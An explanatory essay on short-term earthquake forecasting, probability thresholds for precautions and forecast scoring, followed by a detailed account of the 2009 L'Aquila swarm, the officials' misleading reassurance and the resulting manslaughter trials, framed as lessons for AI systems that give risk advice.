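# What Earthquake Forecasting and the L'Aquila Trial Teach About Risk Advice from AI Systems

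## Forecasts, predictions and warnings

Earthquake forecasting estimates how likely earthquakes are in a given place over a given time. Seismologists can often say that a large earthquake has become far more likely than it was last month, but not that one will strike a particular city on a particular day. The likelihood changes because earthquakes cluster, and each one raises the chance of others nearby for days or weeks. *The Value, Protocols, and Scientific Ethics of Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, 2013) puts the largest short-term increases at about a thousand times the long-term average, yet the probability of a large earthquake over days or weeks rarely exceeds a few percent.

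An adviser on earthquake risk therefore has to decide how to describe a danger that has risen a hundredfold but is still below one percent. "A hundred times the usual danger" and "a 99.9% chance that nothing happens" can both be true of the same week, but people who hear only one will probably act differently from people who hear only the other. Jordan and Jones (2010), in *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, asked what officials should do with such a forecast and whether they should broadcast it. Until recently the adviser was a person or a committee, but it may now be an AI system, such as a chatbot answering a worried resident or a model whose output goes to official forecasters. AI may also produce the forecast behind the advice. *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models* (2026) applies generative machine learning to forecasts that are now made with fixed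 statistical formulas. Seismologists have given this kind of advice for decades, sometimes with disastrous results, and their record is a reasonable place to look for what an AI adviser should do.

### Four kinds of statement

A prediction is a statement that an earthquake of a given size will happen in a given place and time window. The US Geological Survey (USGS) requires all three elements, and its *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities* gives examples of claims too vague to count, such as a magnitude 4 earthquake somewhere in the United States within 30 days. A reliable prediction with a few days' notice would justify even evacuating a city, but nobody can make one. After the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, Italy's civil protection department appointed an international commission to review the field. Its report, *Operational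 Earthquake Forecasting. State of Knowledge and Guidelines for Utilization* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), reviewed the proposed precursors, including radon in groundwater and strange animal behavior, and found that none had yet produced a successful short-term prediction method.

A forecast is a probability, above zero and below one, that an earthquake of a given size will happen in a given place and time window. The window can be as long as thirty years, but the ones relevant here run from a day to a few weeks. Operational earthquake forecasting is the regular issue of authoritative, updated earthquake probabilities to help people decide what to do, and few countries have it. Aftershock forecasts, which cover further earthquakes after one has happened, are more common. Despite the name, these forecasts include the small chance of a larger earthquake. Seismologists can sort a sequence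 into foreshocks, mainshock and aftershocks only once it is over. *Developing, Testing, and Communicating Earthquake Forecasts* (Mizrahi, Dallo and colleagues, 2024) cites a count in which more than 10% of the world's earthquakes of magnitude 6 or greater were followed by a larger one within 60 days and 100 kilometers.

An advisory is an official notice that danger is higher than usual for a limited time, typically several days or a week, without an order to evacuate. It is usually based on a forecast, but someone has to decide to issue it. In March 2009 a magnitude 4.8 earthquake struck near the southern end of California's San Andreas fault. Within hours the state's expert council put the chance of a major earthquake on the fault at 1 to 5% over the next several days. Jordan and Jones, both members of the council, calculated that this was 100 to 500 times the usual level. The state issued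 no formal advisory, although it had issued one in 2001 after a smaller earthquake farther from the fault.

Earthquake early warning is an automatic alert, not a prediction, sent after an earthquake has begun and before strong shaking arrives. Instruments near the source detect the first waves, and the alert travels faster than the damaging ones. This leaves people seconds to tens of seconds, enough time to get under a table but not to leave town.

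### A hundredfold rise in a small number

In a hypothetical town, a destructive earthquake strikes in one week out of every 100,000, or about once in 1,900 years. This is the base rate, which is how often an event happens in an ordinary period of the same length. When a swarm of small shocks begins under the town, seismologists raise the chance for the coming week to 1 in 1,000. The probability gain is the current probability divided by the base rate, here 100. Of a thousand towns in the same position, about 999 would have no destructive earthquake that week.

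The gain shows that the risk has changed, but anyone deciding what to do needs the probability itself. A gain of 100 on a weekly base rate of 1 in 10 million still leaves a probability of only 1 in 100,000.

In real cases, models disagree. Gulia, Tormann and colleagues (2016), in *Short-term probabilistic earthquake risk assessment considering time-dependent b values*, ran several models on the small shocks that preceded the L'Aquila earthquake. They expected an earthquake that large about once in 1,200 years, which is a probability of roughly 0.0002% a day. (They print 0.002%, but their own recurrence time and the increase in probability they report both require the smaller figure.) Just before the earthquake, two versions of the standard clustering model gave 0.005% and 0.01% a day. An experimental model that also tracked the proportion of larger shocks gave 0.45%. These estimates were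 about 20 to 2,000 times the long-run probability, but even the highest left a better than 99% chance of no such earthquake that day.

### When a small probability is enough to act on

Whether 1 in 1,000 is a lot depends on what someone proposes to do about it. Let a precaution cost C, let L be the loss it would prevent if the earthquake came, and let p be the probability that it comes. Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, derive the rule for volcanoes. Douglas and Azarbakht (2020), in *Cost–benefit analyses to assess the potential of Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, apply it to earthquakes, with four possible outcomes:

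| | No damaging shaking | Damaging shaking |
|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | C | C |
| Do nothing | 0 | L |

People who take the precaution bear its cost, C, whether or not an earthquake follows. People who do nothing lose L with probability p, an average loss of pL. Acting is better on average when C is less than pL, and dividing both sides by L gives the cost-loss rule, which is to act when p > C/L. L includes only the losses that the precaution would prevent. For evacuation, L excludes damage to buildings, because evacuation protects only people.

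Back in the invented town, a household considers sleeping for the week in a room with no heavy furniture. Price the bother at $2. Suppose that in a destructive earthquake the wardrobe by the bed would have a 1 in 100 chance of killing someone, and value a life at $1 million, the figure Gulia and colleagues use. Then L is $10,000 and the threshold C/L is 1 in 5,000. In an ordinary week the probability is 1 in 100,000, far too low to bother. In the week of the swarm it is 1 in 1,000, five times the threshold, and the household should change rooms. (Bolting the wardrobe to the wall is a different matter. It protects for years, so it can be worth the money with no forecast at all.)

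Now suppose the mayor considers evacuating everyone for the same week. For an evacuation, Marzocchi and Woo write the ratio as

C/L = (R/V) / E

where R is the cost per evacuee, V the value placed on saving a life, and E the share of evacuees who would otherwise die. The size of the town cancels out. Gulia and colleagues tried evacuation costs of $20, $50 and $500 per person per day. At $50 a week away costs $350, and if one resident in a hundred would die by staying, the threshold is 0.00035 divided by 0.01, or 3.5%. The forecast is 0.1%, so it falls short by a factor of 35. Even at $20 a day the threshold is 1.4%. One forecast is thus good grounds for changing bedrooms and poor grounds for emptying the town, and the seismologists need not have made any mistake.

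A town could also evacuate only its weakest houses. Suppose that one in five people in those houses would die. At $20 a day, the threshold for moving just those people drops to 0.07%, and the forecast exceeds it. *When are mitigation actions warranted* (van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi, 2010) similarly concludes from L'Aquila that evacuation is "rarely cost-effective" and that future plans should target the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil. Using the experimental model, however, Gulia and colleagues found that three days before the earthquake, the risk had passed the $50 threshold for people in the most vulnerable buildings. This is a retrospective result from one sequence, and they say the model needs testing on many others, including swarms that were not followed by a large earthquake. Still, it shows that the case for evacuation can depend heavily on the choice of model.

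Precautions have to be very cheap to be worth taking at the low probabilities typical of earthquake forecasts. Douglas and Azarbakht price an hour spent roping gas cylinders upright at $20, against an expected loss of $10,000 from fire. The work is therefore worthwhile only above a probability of 0.2%, twice the probability in the invented town. Forecasters can give much higher probabilities for hurricanes and floods, and sometimes for volcanic eruptions, which can justify more expensive measures. For Vesuvius, Marzocchi and Woo took €8,000 as the cost per person of a three-month evacuation, €800,000 as the value of a life and one in ten as the share of evacuees whose lives would be saved, which puts the threshold at 10%. They argue that the threshold depends on what residents stand to lose rather than on how sure a scientist would like to be, though a volcanologist may think 10% much too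 uncertain to call an evacuation.

The calculation omits the fact that repeated false alarms can damage scientists' credibility, and that regular forecasts may leave the public better prepared, a benefit that is hard to price. Someone also has to choose V. Marzocchi and Woo inferred theirs from an official offer of €30,000 to each family that would move out of the danger zone around Vesuvius, and from a roughly 1 in 100 lifetime chance of dying in an eruption for those who stayed.

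### Giving a probability and deciding what to do

Seismologists can estimate p, but they have no special knowledge of C and L, which differ between a hospital, a museum and a family with a newborn. C and L also involve judgments about money and lives that the people affected or their elected officials should make. Jordan therefore wants forecasting systems to separate the scientists' job of estimating the hazard from the decisions of civil protection authorities and individuals. He concedes that in most countries scientists often advise the public beyond their authority and their knowledge of the situation.

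Scientists can easily move from forecasting to giving advice without noticing. A scientist who tells residents that the weekly chance is about 1 in 1,000 has given a forecast. Adding that they don't need to sleep elsewhere involves an assumption about how hard it would be for them to do so and what they might lose by staying home. But if scientists give only the number, residents have to decide for themselves what probability would justify leaving. Most people have never worked out such a threshold and would struggle to do it during a swarm. Jordan, Chen and colleagues recommend that agencies set probability thresholds for their alerts, using a cost-benefit analysis that includes less tangible gains such as psychological preparedness.

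### Judging a forecast afterwards

In August 1989, after a moderate earthquake south of San Francisco, California's emergency office issued an advisory that a larger shock could follow within five days. None did within that period, but according to USGS, the magnitude 6.9 Loma Prieta earthquake hit the region 69 days after the advisory. The office had warned only that a larger shock was possible, and usually none follows that soon, so the outcome doesn't show that the advisory was a false alarm or a near miss.

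The same holds for forecasts that give a probability. Suppose one forecaster gives the invented town a 1 in 1,000 chance of an earthquake that week and another gives 1 in 100,000. A quiet week is almost equally likely under both forecasts, so it provides little evidence about which is better. An earthquake would favor the first forecaster over the second by 100 to 1. But it would also favor an amateur who had announced a 90% chance over the first forecaster by 900 to 1, and the amateur may make such announcements every month. Judging forecasters by a single success therefore rewards whoever gives the highest probability.

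Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events then happen, can be tested only over many forecasts. If a forecaster gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 on 10,000 separate occasions, about ten should end in an earthquake. Forty earthquakes would mean that the forecaster had been setting the probability too low, and none would mean too high. A thousand occasions are not enough, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see no earthquake in more than a third of such sets.

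No single town has enough earthquake swarms to test forecasts well, so seismologists pool forecasts across a whole country. Spassiani, Falcone and colleagues (2023), in *Operational Earthquake Forecasting in Italy*, tested 3,407 weekly forecasts for each of 8,993 map cells. Of these roughly 30 million combinations of place and week, 151 contained an earthquake of magnitude 4 or more. The system had forecast fewer, which they attribute to the many small shocks that go unrecorded just after a very strong one. Because earthquakes cluster and the weekly windows overlapped, the 30 million combinations provide much less evidence than 30 million independent trials would.

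Calibration alone is also too easy to achieve. A forecaster who quotes the long-term average every week will be well calibrated and of no use during a swarm. Statisticians therefore use scoring rules, which give each forecast a mark once the outcome is known. A rule is proper if nobody can expect a better mark than by stating the true probability. One such rule is the logarithmic score: the mark is the logarithm of whatever probability the forecaster gave to the thing that then happened. If the true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the average mark is

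q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

which is highest when p = q. Suppose 1 in 1,000 is the true figure, and follow the first two forecasters through 1,000 such weeks with one earthquake among them. The one who said 1 in 1,000 loses about 0.001 points to the other in each quiet week, roughly one point in all, and gains 4.6 points in the week of the earthquake. Zhuang and Sornette (2026), in *How to quantify earthquake predictability*, use the same kind of average gain, measured against a constant long-term rate, to define how predictable earthquakes are in the first place.

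The choice of scoring rule matters most when a forecaster says there is no chance of an earthquake. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) compares the logarithmic score with the Brier score, a proper rule that uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000, about what one model gave for the L'Aquila area in the days before the earthquake, a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 0.3%. The same forecast of zero has an expected logarithmic score of minus infinity, because a single earthquake is enough to produce that score.

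## What was known and what people were told at L'Aquila in 2009

Seismologists knew the long-term earthquake danger at L'Aquila well. The city, the capital of the Abruzzo region, lies in a belt of the central Apennines that Italy's 2004 hazard map marks as one of the most dangerous in the country. Earthquakes in 1349, 1461 and 1703 damaged it at least as badly as the 2009 earthquake did. Technical experts for the prosecution later estimated that such strong shaking recurs every 325 to 475 years on average, depending on the method. In the first months of 2009 the short-term danger rose, and officials had to decide what to tell people about it.

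### The swarm and the radon predictions

Small shocks became frequent in January 2009. The trial court's written reasons, the Tribunale di L'Aquila's *Motivazione*, reproduce the national seismological institute's list. For the L'Aquila district, it lists between two and seven shocks in each month it covers from June to December 2008, then 69 in January, 78 in February and 100 in March. The neighboring districts had fewer than before. The court took these totals as evidence of marked growth that peaked in March, but 65 of March's 100 shocks came on the last two days, starting with one of magnitude 4.1 on the afternoon of the 30th. Until then March had been quieter than January or February, and anyone who checked the list on the 29th could reasonably have thought that the swarm was fading.

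Residents felt some of the shocks, and some schools evacuated. Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at the nearby Gran Sasso physics laboratory, added to the worry with a series of predictions based on radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of rock. Radon levels fluctuate around earthquakes, but they also fluctuate when no earthquake follows. Because the gas disperses in the air, it is also hard to tell from a high reading where a shock would be centered. According to Demichelis and Ongaro (2024), in *Public understanding and scientific uncertainty*, Giuliani told the L'Aquila authorities on 29 March to expect a strong earthquake within a week, probably centered on Sulmona, about 40 kilometers away. The earthquake struck L'Aquila instead, just after that week ended. In *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, the international commission that Italy appointed after the disaster counted at least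 two false alarms by Giuliani, on 17 February and 30 March, and found no evidence that he had given the authorities a valid prediction of the earthquake.

Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, had lost patience with Giuliani by 12 March. In a phone call that investigators recorded that day, a colleague told Bertolaso that "that fool" was again announcing a devastating earthquake for that night and that people in L'Aquila were extremely anxious. Bertolaso replied that he would report Giuliani for causing alarm, according to the transcript in l'Unità (2010).

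The magnitude 4.1 shock of 30 March set off a new panic. That evening Bertolaso phoned Daniela Stati, the regional official responsible for civil protection. The police had recorded this call too, in an unrelated investigation, and the newspaper La Repubblica later revealed it. In the transcript on the news site Blitz Quotidiano, Bertolaso tells Stati that he is sending the country's leading earthquake experts to L'Aquila the next day, to silence "any imbecile" and calm people's worries. He tells her, "It's more of a media operation, you understand?" He says the experts will call the situation normal and say that a hundred shocks of magnitude 4 are better than silence, because the shocks release energy and the harmful one will never come. He wants the press to know that officials are holding the meeting to reassure people, not because they are frightened themselves.

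In its press release, the department announced a different purpose, to give the people of Abruzzo all the information scientists had about the recent activity. But Bertolaso had already decided what the scientists would conclude.

### The interview and the meeting of 31 March

On the day of the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, a hydraulic engineer and Bertolaso's deputy, told a television reporter that there was no danger, which as a forecast amounts to a probability of zero. He said he had told the mayor of Sulmona the same thing, and that the scientific community kept confirming to him that the situation was actually favorable because of a continuous discharge of energy. He also invited residents to stay calm and drink a glass of Montepulciano, as Marco Travaglio recalls in a column carried by Blitz Quotidiano. The exchange became known as the "glass of wine interview."

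Accounts differ on whether he said this before or after the experts met. Demichelis and Ongaro put the interview after the meeting, as does The Conversation's *L'Aquila earthquake scientists freed but political lessons remain*. That order makes the interview look like a report of the experts' conclusions. *Lessons Learned from L'Aquila Trial for Scientists' Communication* (2017), a conference paper on the findings of the appeal and supreme courts, puts the interview first. Blitz Quotidiano's report on the supreme court's ruling also places De Bernardinis's remarks just before the meeting. Bertolaso's phone call fits this order, since it already contained the energy argument a day before the experts met.

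Viewers could hardly have known the order of events. The next morning, at least two television stations and a newspaper reported the contents of the interview as the scientists' own announcement. This may be why later accounts so often get the order wrong.

The meeting of the Major Risks Commission, the expert body that advises the Civil Protection Department, began at about 18:30 and lasted an hour or less. De Bernardinis sat with six scientists and engineers, all of whom would later stand trial with him. They included Franco Barberi, a volcanologist and the commission's deputy chairman, Enzo Boschi, the head of the national seismological institute, and Claudio Eva, a geophysicist from Genoa. Stati and the mayor of L'Aquila attended as well. Nobody made a full recording, so the official minutes are the main source for what the experts said. Beside the interview, they look like this:

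| | Minutes of the meeting | De Bernardinis on television |
|---|---|---|
| A strong earthquake soon | Improbable, but impossible to rule out absolutely (Boschi) | No danger |
| The small shocks | No reason to consider them a precursor of a strong event | A continuous discharge of energy, which is favorable |
| Damage | To be expected in brittle structures | Little so far |

Eva also remarked, according to the minutes, that nobody could promise there would be no earthquakes in a seismic area like L'Aquila.

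The minutes are limited evidence because the participants signed them on the afternoon of 6 April, hours after the earthquake, when each had good reason to want his caution on record. Boschi himself later called them irrelevant because they dated from after the earthquake. A television interview with Barberi, which the Tribunale di L'Aquila transcribes, is better evidence because he gave it before the earthquake. He said that swarms like this one are fairly common and very rarely develop into anything more critical, but that he could not say a stronger shock was impossible, because scientists cannot predict earthquakes. His statement was accurate and reached the public, so residents who followed the news may have heard one official deny the danger and another decline to rule it out.

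The experts' own message had weaknesses too. According to the international commission's English version of the minutes, there was no reason to consider small shocks "a sure precursor" of a strong one, which is correct. The Italian sentence, as the Tribunale di L'Aquila and Blitz Quotidiano quote it, has no word for "sure," so a resident could easily take it to mean that the shocks had no bearing on what might come next. Yet a department document handed out at the meeting linked the city's strongest earthquakes, including those of 1461 and 1703, to sequences that sometimes begin with foreshocks. Shore (2012), in *But since the affairs of men rest still uncertain*, also objects that the minutes contain nothing quantitative.

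Boschi's recollections help explain why the discussion was so thin. In a television interview reported by Blitz Quotidiano, he said the main topic was whether anyone could predict earthquakes, and the experts answered that nobody could. That answered Giuliani, but it didn't tell residents how worried to be or what precautions to take. In an account in a document of the Camera dei Deputati, the lower house of parliament, Boschi describes an irregular meeting full of people he did not know, which De Bernardinis suddenly broke off at 19:30 without any agreed decision. He complained that nobody had discussed what action to take. Boschi had his own position to defend, but his account fits the meeting's short length and the purpose Bertolaso had described on the phone.

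Shore argues that only the scientists could check what the public was hearing and that they should have spoken up immediately, but they did not. By the day of the 2012 trial verdict, the two messages had merged to the point that Blitz Quotidiano attributed to the commission's members a forecast that the swarm would slowly thin out, with small and harmless shocks.

### Why small shocks do not use up the energy

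The energy argument is right that earthquakes release strain built up in the rock, but small ones release far too little to leave much less for a large one. The energy of an earthquake of magnitude M is proportional to 10^(1.5M), so it increases about 32-fold with each whole step of magnitude. An earthquake of magnitude 2 therefore releases a millionth of the energy of one of magnitude 6. Over the long run, an active fault system has roughly 10,000 earthquakes of magnitude 2 for every one of magnitude 6, so all the small ones together release 1% of the energy of the large one.

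Even Bertolaso's hundred shocks of magnitude 4 would have released less than 4% of the energy of a magnitude 6.3 earthquake, and by the time of the meeting L'Aquila had had only one shock of magnitude 4 or more. Its magnitude is usually given as 4.1, on a local scale, but it was 4.4 on the moment magnitude scale, the scale used for the 6.3 figure for the earthquake of 6 April. It released about one seven-hundredth of the later earthquake's energy. All the other shocks between January and the meeting together released less than half as much energy as that one.

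A larger error is to think that small shocks gradually drain the stress from a fault. An earthquake releases stress in one place but can add to it nearby, setting off further earthquakes. In the clustering models that seismologists use, any shock, however small, can therefore trigger others, including larger ones. The number of small shocks is also a rough guide to the chance of a big one, because earthquakes become about ten times less frequent with each step up in magnitude. If that ratio holds when small shocks become ten times as common, large ones should also become about ten times as common, though from a very low level. The swarm was therefore a reason to think a destructive earthquake was more likely, but De Bernardinis had told people the opposite.

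### The probability that week

Italy had no regular public forecast that quantified the danger. The national seismological institute began producing daily forecasts as a scientific test on the morning of 7 April, the day after the earthquake.

A seismologist at the meeting could still have roughly estimated the chance of a larger earthquake. *Time-Dependent Risk Estimation and Cost-Benefit Analysis for Mitigation Actions* (van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi, 2009) gives a 2 to 5% chance that a moderate earthquake leads to another as large or larger. The earthquake of 6 April, at magnitude 6.3, was 1.9 units above the 4.4 of 30 March. Earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, so those of 6.3 or more are about 80 times rarer than those of 4.4 or more. Dividing 2 to 5% by 80 gives a chance of between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 1,600 for an earthquake of 6.3 or more. For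 one of 5.4 or more, which could still damage weak buildings, the same method gives between 1 in 500 and 1 in 200.

Gulia and colleagues later ran two versions of the standard clustering model, which gave similar results. If each version's daily rate from just before the earthquake had held for a week, the chance over that week would have been about 1 in 3,000 or 1 in 1,400. The experimental model's rate would have made it about 1 in 30, but its developers published that result seven years after the earthquake.

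From the evidence available on 31 March, an official could have told residents that the coming week had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of an earthquake like the one on 6 April. That is about thirty times the usual weekly chance, if such earthquakes come once in 1,200 years. The official would still have said, correctly, that such an earthquake would probably not happen that week.

A chance of 1 in 2,000 was too low to justify evacuating the city. Van Stiphout and colleagues observe that seismologists in such a crisis usually rely on past experience, basic statistics and "gut feeling," which nobody else can reproduce and officials find hard to use. They instead calculated how the hazard changed, estimated the resulting losses and weighed those losses against the cost of evacuating. They found that evacuation is rarely cost-effective.

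The earthquake killed 309 people and drove at least 65,000 from their homes, so roughly 1 in 200 people in the worst-hit areas died. With the earlier figures of $20 a day for each evacuee and $1 million for a life, the cost-loss rule would have justified a week's evacuation only if the probability of the earthquake was nearly 3% or higher. The estimate of 1 in 2,000 is about one-sixtieth of that.

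The deaths were very unevenly spread, however. The prosecution's experts counted 305 victims by early May, and 135 of them had died in just 15 reinforced-concrete buildings, about 1% of the city's concrete buildings. The rest died in masonry buildings. Moving people out of the most dangerous buildings would have cost far less per life saved, if someone had identified those buildings beforehand.

### The night of 5 April

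Few residents seem to have expected an evacuation. One resident quoted in The Conversation accepted that it "was not an option" and that nobody could have predicted the earthquake, and asked only for "clearer information on risks in order to make our choices." For many families, the choice was whether to stay indoors after a strong shock. People in L'Aquila had long gone outside after one and spent the rest of the night in the open or in their cars. This meant losing a night's sleep but required no forecast. It could protect people only if the shock that sent them outside came before the destructive one.

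On the night of 5 April, a shock of magnitude 3.9 struck at 22:48 and another of 3.5 at 0:39. Some people went out to sleep in their cars, and many others stayed in bed. At 3:32 the magnitude 6.3 earthquake broke a fault directly beneath the city. It killed 309 people, injured about 1,600, and left some 20,000 buildings destroyed or uninhabitable.

According to Demichelis and Ongaro, staff of the Civil Protection Department had instructions to tell worried residents to calm down and go home because everything was under control. Shore reports that residents testified at the trial that the commission's statements had led them to change their usual reaction to the shocks. The prosecutors based their manslaughter case on the 37 deaths, out of 309, in which they believed they could show that reassurance had kept the victim indoors.

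This testimony calls for some caution. The court heard the first witnesses in October 2011, two and a half years after the earthquake. Many were seeking damages, and bereaved relatives had to explain the decisions of people who had died. Other things may also have kept people inside, such as three months of shocks that had done little harm. But the witnesses described a change in behavior as well as a feeling of reassurance. They said that people who used to go outside after a strong shock stayed inside that week.

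## The L'Aquila trials and the civil suits that followed

Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and the six scientists and engineers from the meeting of 31 March with negligent manslaughter and negligent injury. They named 37 dead and five injured people, and alleged that the defendants' conduct alone had led these victims to stay indoors. Three courts heard the case, ending with the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court of appeal.

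| Court | The six scientists and engineers | De Bernardinis |
|---|---|---|
| Trial court, October 2012 | Guilty over 29 deaths and 4 injuries, six years each | The same |
| Appeal court, November 2014 | Cleared | Guilty over 13 deaths, cleared over 16; two years, suspended |
| Court of Cassation, November 2015 | Acquittals upheld | Conviction upheld |

### The conviction of all seven

Marco Billi tried the case alone, without a jury, over 31 hearings. He sentenced each defendant to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutor had requested, according to Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed*. He also barred them from public service for life and ordered them to pay about $10.2 million in costs and damages, as Columbia Law School's *Italian Scientists' Convictions for Not Predicting Earthquake Reversed* reports. All seven stayed free while they appealed.

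Billi based the participants' duty on Italy's 1992 civil protection law. The law makes forecasting and preventing risks part of civil protection's work, and it lists informing the population as a means of prevention. He considered the meeting a true session of the Major Risks Commission, so he held that everyone who took part had this duty.

Billi accepted that nobody can predict the date, place or magnitude of an earthquake. But he thought the defendants could have analyzed the risk, which also depends on how weak the buildings are and how many people live in them. In his 943 pages of reasons, quoted by Blitz Quotidiano, he called their statements "approximate, generic and ineffective." He judged the seven as a group, attributing what one said at the meeting to all of them and treating the specialists' knowledge as if all of them shared it. De Bernardinis had said in a television interview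 that there was no danger, and Billi counted this against the whole group too. He considered their guilt "particularly high" because they had joined consciously and uncritically in Bertolaso's "media operation."

Italian legal scholars mostly disliked this reasoning. Crispi (2018), in *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale*, collects their objections, one of which is that nobody can foresee the damage from an earthquake without foreseeing the earthquake. This is wrong as seismology, since a hazard map gives the chance of damaging shaking without predicting any particular earthquake, but it is a better point about criminal law. Manslaughter consists of causing a death, and Billi made the risk of an earthquake the thing to be foreseen, which is much easier to foresee than the harm named in the criminal code. One critic whom Crispi cites called the result a trial of science without the science.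 Billi had appointed no independent experts to establish what a competent seismologist could have concluded on 31 March.

### Proving why someone stayed indoors

A careless assessment is manslaughter only if somebody died because of it. Prosecutors had to show that the defendants' words changed a person's decision, and that this decision put them inside a building when it collapsed. The defense answered that the residents had chosen freely, which broke the chain of causation. Billi replied that a choice based on false or incomplete information only appears free. According to Crispi, *Terremoto dell'Aquila e responsabilità penale* (Galluccio, 2014) objects that this confuses fault with causation. A message can cause a decision by giving someone a reason for it, whether or not the message is true.

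All three courts started from a 2002 Court of Cassation ruling, known as *Franzese*, to decide what counts as proof. Under *Franzese*, a judge needs a general rule, taken from science or common experience, that links this kind of conduct to this kind of result, and must then rule out other explanations in the case at hand. The rule can be statistically weak. Billi borrowed an example from medicine. People who eat shellfish seldom suffer dangerous throat swelling, but if a man's throat swells soon after he eats some, and he hasn't been exposed to any of the few other possible causes, a doctor can safely attribute the swelling to the shellfish.

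Billi took his general rule from the theory of "social representations," presented by a cultural anthropologist whom the prosecution had called. The theory holds that what institutions say shapes how people understand a danger and respond to it, especially if science seems to support it. As a fallback, Billi relied on the everyday observation that people listen to authorities, and more so when they are afraid. He then asked three things about each victim: how the person had reacted to earlier shocks, whether news of the meeting had reached them, and how they behaved afterwards.

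The Tribunale di L'Aquila recounts in detail the case of Luigi Giugno, his wife Giovanna Berardini and their small son Francesco. Giugno's parents had taken him outdoors "at the slightest shock" since he was a child, and after evening shocks the family slept in the car. On 30 March, during a shift with the state forestry corps, he checked that his wife, mother and sister had all left their homes. The next morning he and his sister Linda planned to spend that night outside. After he heard about the meeting, he began teasing Linda for leaving a blanket, water and biscuits by her door, and he talked about the discharge of energy. On the night of 5 April, after the second shock, Linda urged him on the phone to go out. He stayed in, and he, Giovanna and Francesco died.

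Giugno had other possible reasons to stay inside. Berardini was due to give birth the next day, and in September 2009 Linda had told police that Giugno didn't want to wake Berardini or the boy. Firefighters had also looked over the building after the shock of 30 March and said it would never collapse. Billi dismissed both reasons because Berardini had been heavily pregnant on 30 March too and had still gone straight outside, and the firefighters had made only a quick visual check at a neighbor's request. He concluded that the news of the meeting was the "absolutely prevalent and dominant" reason, if not the only one, and that without it the family would certainly have been outdoors at 3:32.

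"Certainly" is a strong word here, because an afternoon shock a week before a birth differs from a midnight shock on the eve of it. Even a couple who had kept all their old habits might have decided that one night in bed was worth the risk. The evidence does show that what Giugno said and did changed markedly within a few days, and his phrase about energy suggests where the change came from. Reassurance therefore probably kept the family in, but it is less clear whether the evidence proves this beyond reasonable doubt.

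Billi found the link unproven for eight of the dead and one of the injured, and his findings differed even among people in the same building. Of the nine people in the indictment who died at 6/B Via Campo di Fossa, he found the link proven for six. At a student residence he found it proven for one student who died and four who were hurt, but not for another student who died or for the injured night watchman, who had an obvious other reason to be inside. Neighbors had felt the same shocks and could see the same news, so the outcome depended on what witnesses could establish about each person. Under Billi's test, someone who had never gone outside after a shock could not have been persuaded to stop doing so. The case for a victim also failed if nobody could tell the court about the victim's habits or what the victim had heard, however reassured that person had been.

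### Why the appeal court cleared the scientists

Three judges heard the appeal in October and November 2014. According to Blitz Quotidiano, the prosecutor, Romolo Como, asked them to uphold the convictions and insisted that this was not a trial of science, while the state's lawyers asked them to acquit the scientists.

The appeal judges disagreed with Billi that the 1992 civil protection law was the source of the defendants' duty. The law sets out the aims of civil protection but not how to assess a swarm of earthquakes, so a scientist could not break it by assessing one badly. The prosecution therefore had to prove ordinary carelessness against each defendant separately. The judges also found that the 31 March meeting was informal because it had not met the legal requirements for a session of the Major Risks Commission, and that each man was responsible only for what he had said himself.

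The judges considered whether the experts' opinions were correct by the standards of the time, which Billi had not done. They found no evidence that a different assessment had been possible, and nothing reassuring in what the scientists had said. The first finding is nearly right. The experts could have estimated the danger at roughly 1 in 2,000 for the week, but that estimate is consistent with Boschi's view that a strong earthquake was improbable and could not be excluded. Omitting it made the advice less useful but not false. The second finding is generous to the scientists, because the minutes deny that small shocks are a reason to expect a strong one and never mention that they make one more likely.

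The judges then considered whether the scientists should have spoken to the public, and held that this was the Civil Protection Department's job. The letter calling the experts to L'Aquila had not mentioned communication, and the experts had understood that they were advising the department. Only one of them, Barberi, had given interviews, in which he said that nobody can predict earthquakes. The judges thought any comfort viewers took from this came from the doubt he had cast on Giuliani's predictions. No witness had named Barberi's words as a reason for staying indoors.

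### Why De Bernardinis remained guilty

No written rule applied to De Bernardinis either, so the appeal judges relied on the general duty not to harm others. They found him careless in two ways. He had assessed the swarm on television without being a seismologist and without waiting to hear the seismologists he was about to meet. He had also reassured people without grounds, using an incorrect theory about energy. By the press conference after the meeting, he had heard Boschi decline to rule out a stronger shock and could have corrected himself. Instead, according to Crispi, he added that nobody expected a shock stronger than those already felt.

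In the judges' view, a careful official would have listened to the experts before issuing a statement that reported what they had said. The judges cleared Mauro Dolce, who ran the seismic-risk office in the same department as De Bernardinis, so being a government employee does not explain why De Bernardinis was treated differently from the others.

The judges also changed the reasoning on causation. They rejected the anthropologist's theory because nobody had tested it, its error rate was unknown, and other specialists had not checked it. They kept the rule, drawn from common experience, that people give great weight to an authority who appears to have science behind him. For each victim, they then looked for a settled habit of going outside, direct contact with De Bernardinis's own words, and a change of behavior afterwards. This test was narrower than Billi's, which required only general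 news of the meeting, and it probably explains much of the drop from 29 deaths to 13. The night's events had also made De Bernardinis seem right. He had said that the shocks would not get stronger, and neither of the two before the destructive earthquake was stronger than the one on 30 March.

Even this smaller conviction has a weak point, foreseeability. Crispi argues that the judges showed De Bernardinis could foresee people relaxing, but not that he could foresee them dying. The judges reasoned that the deaths were foreseeable because nobody could rule out a strong earthquake, and Crispi objects that this is not enough to make one foreseeable. A fair reply is that an official who announces that there is no danger has to consider whether there might be, and that a strong earthquake was well known to be possible in one of the most hazardous parts of Italy. But this reply works only if a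 court will call a harm foreseeable when its chance that week was about 1 in 2,000.

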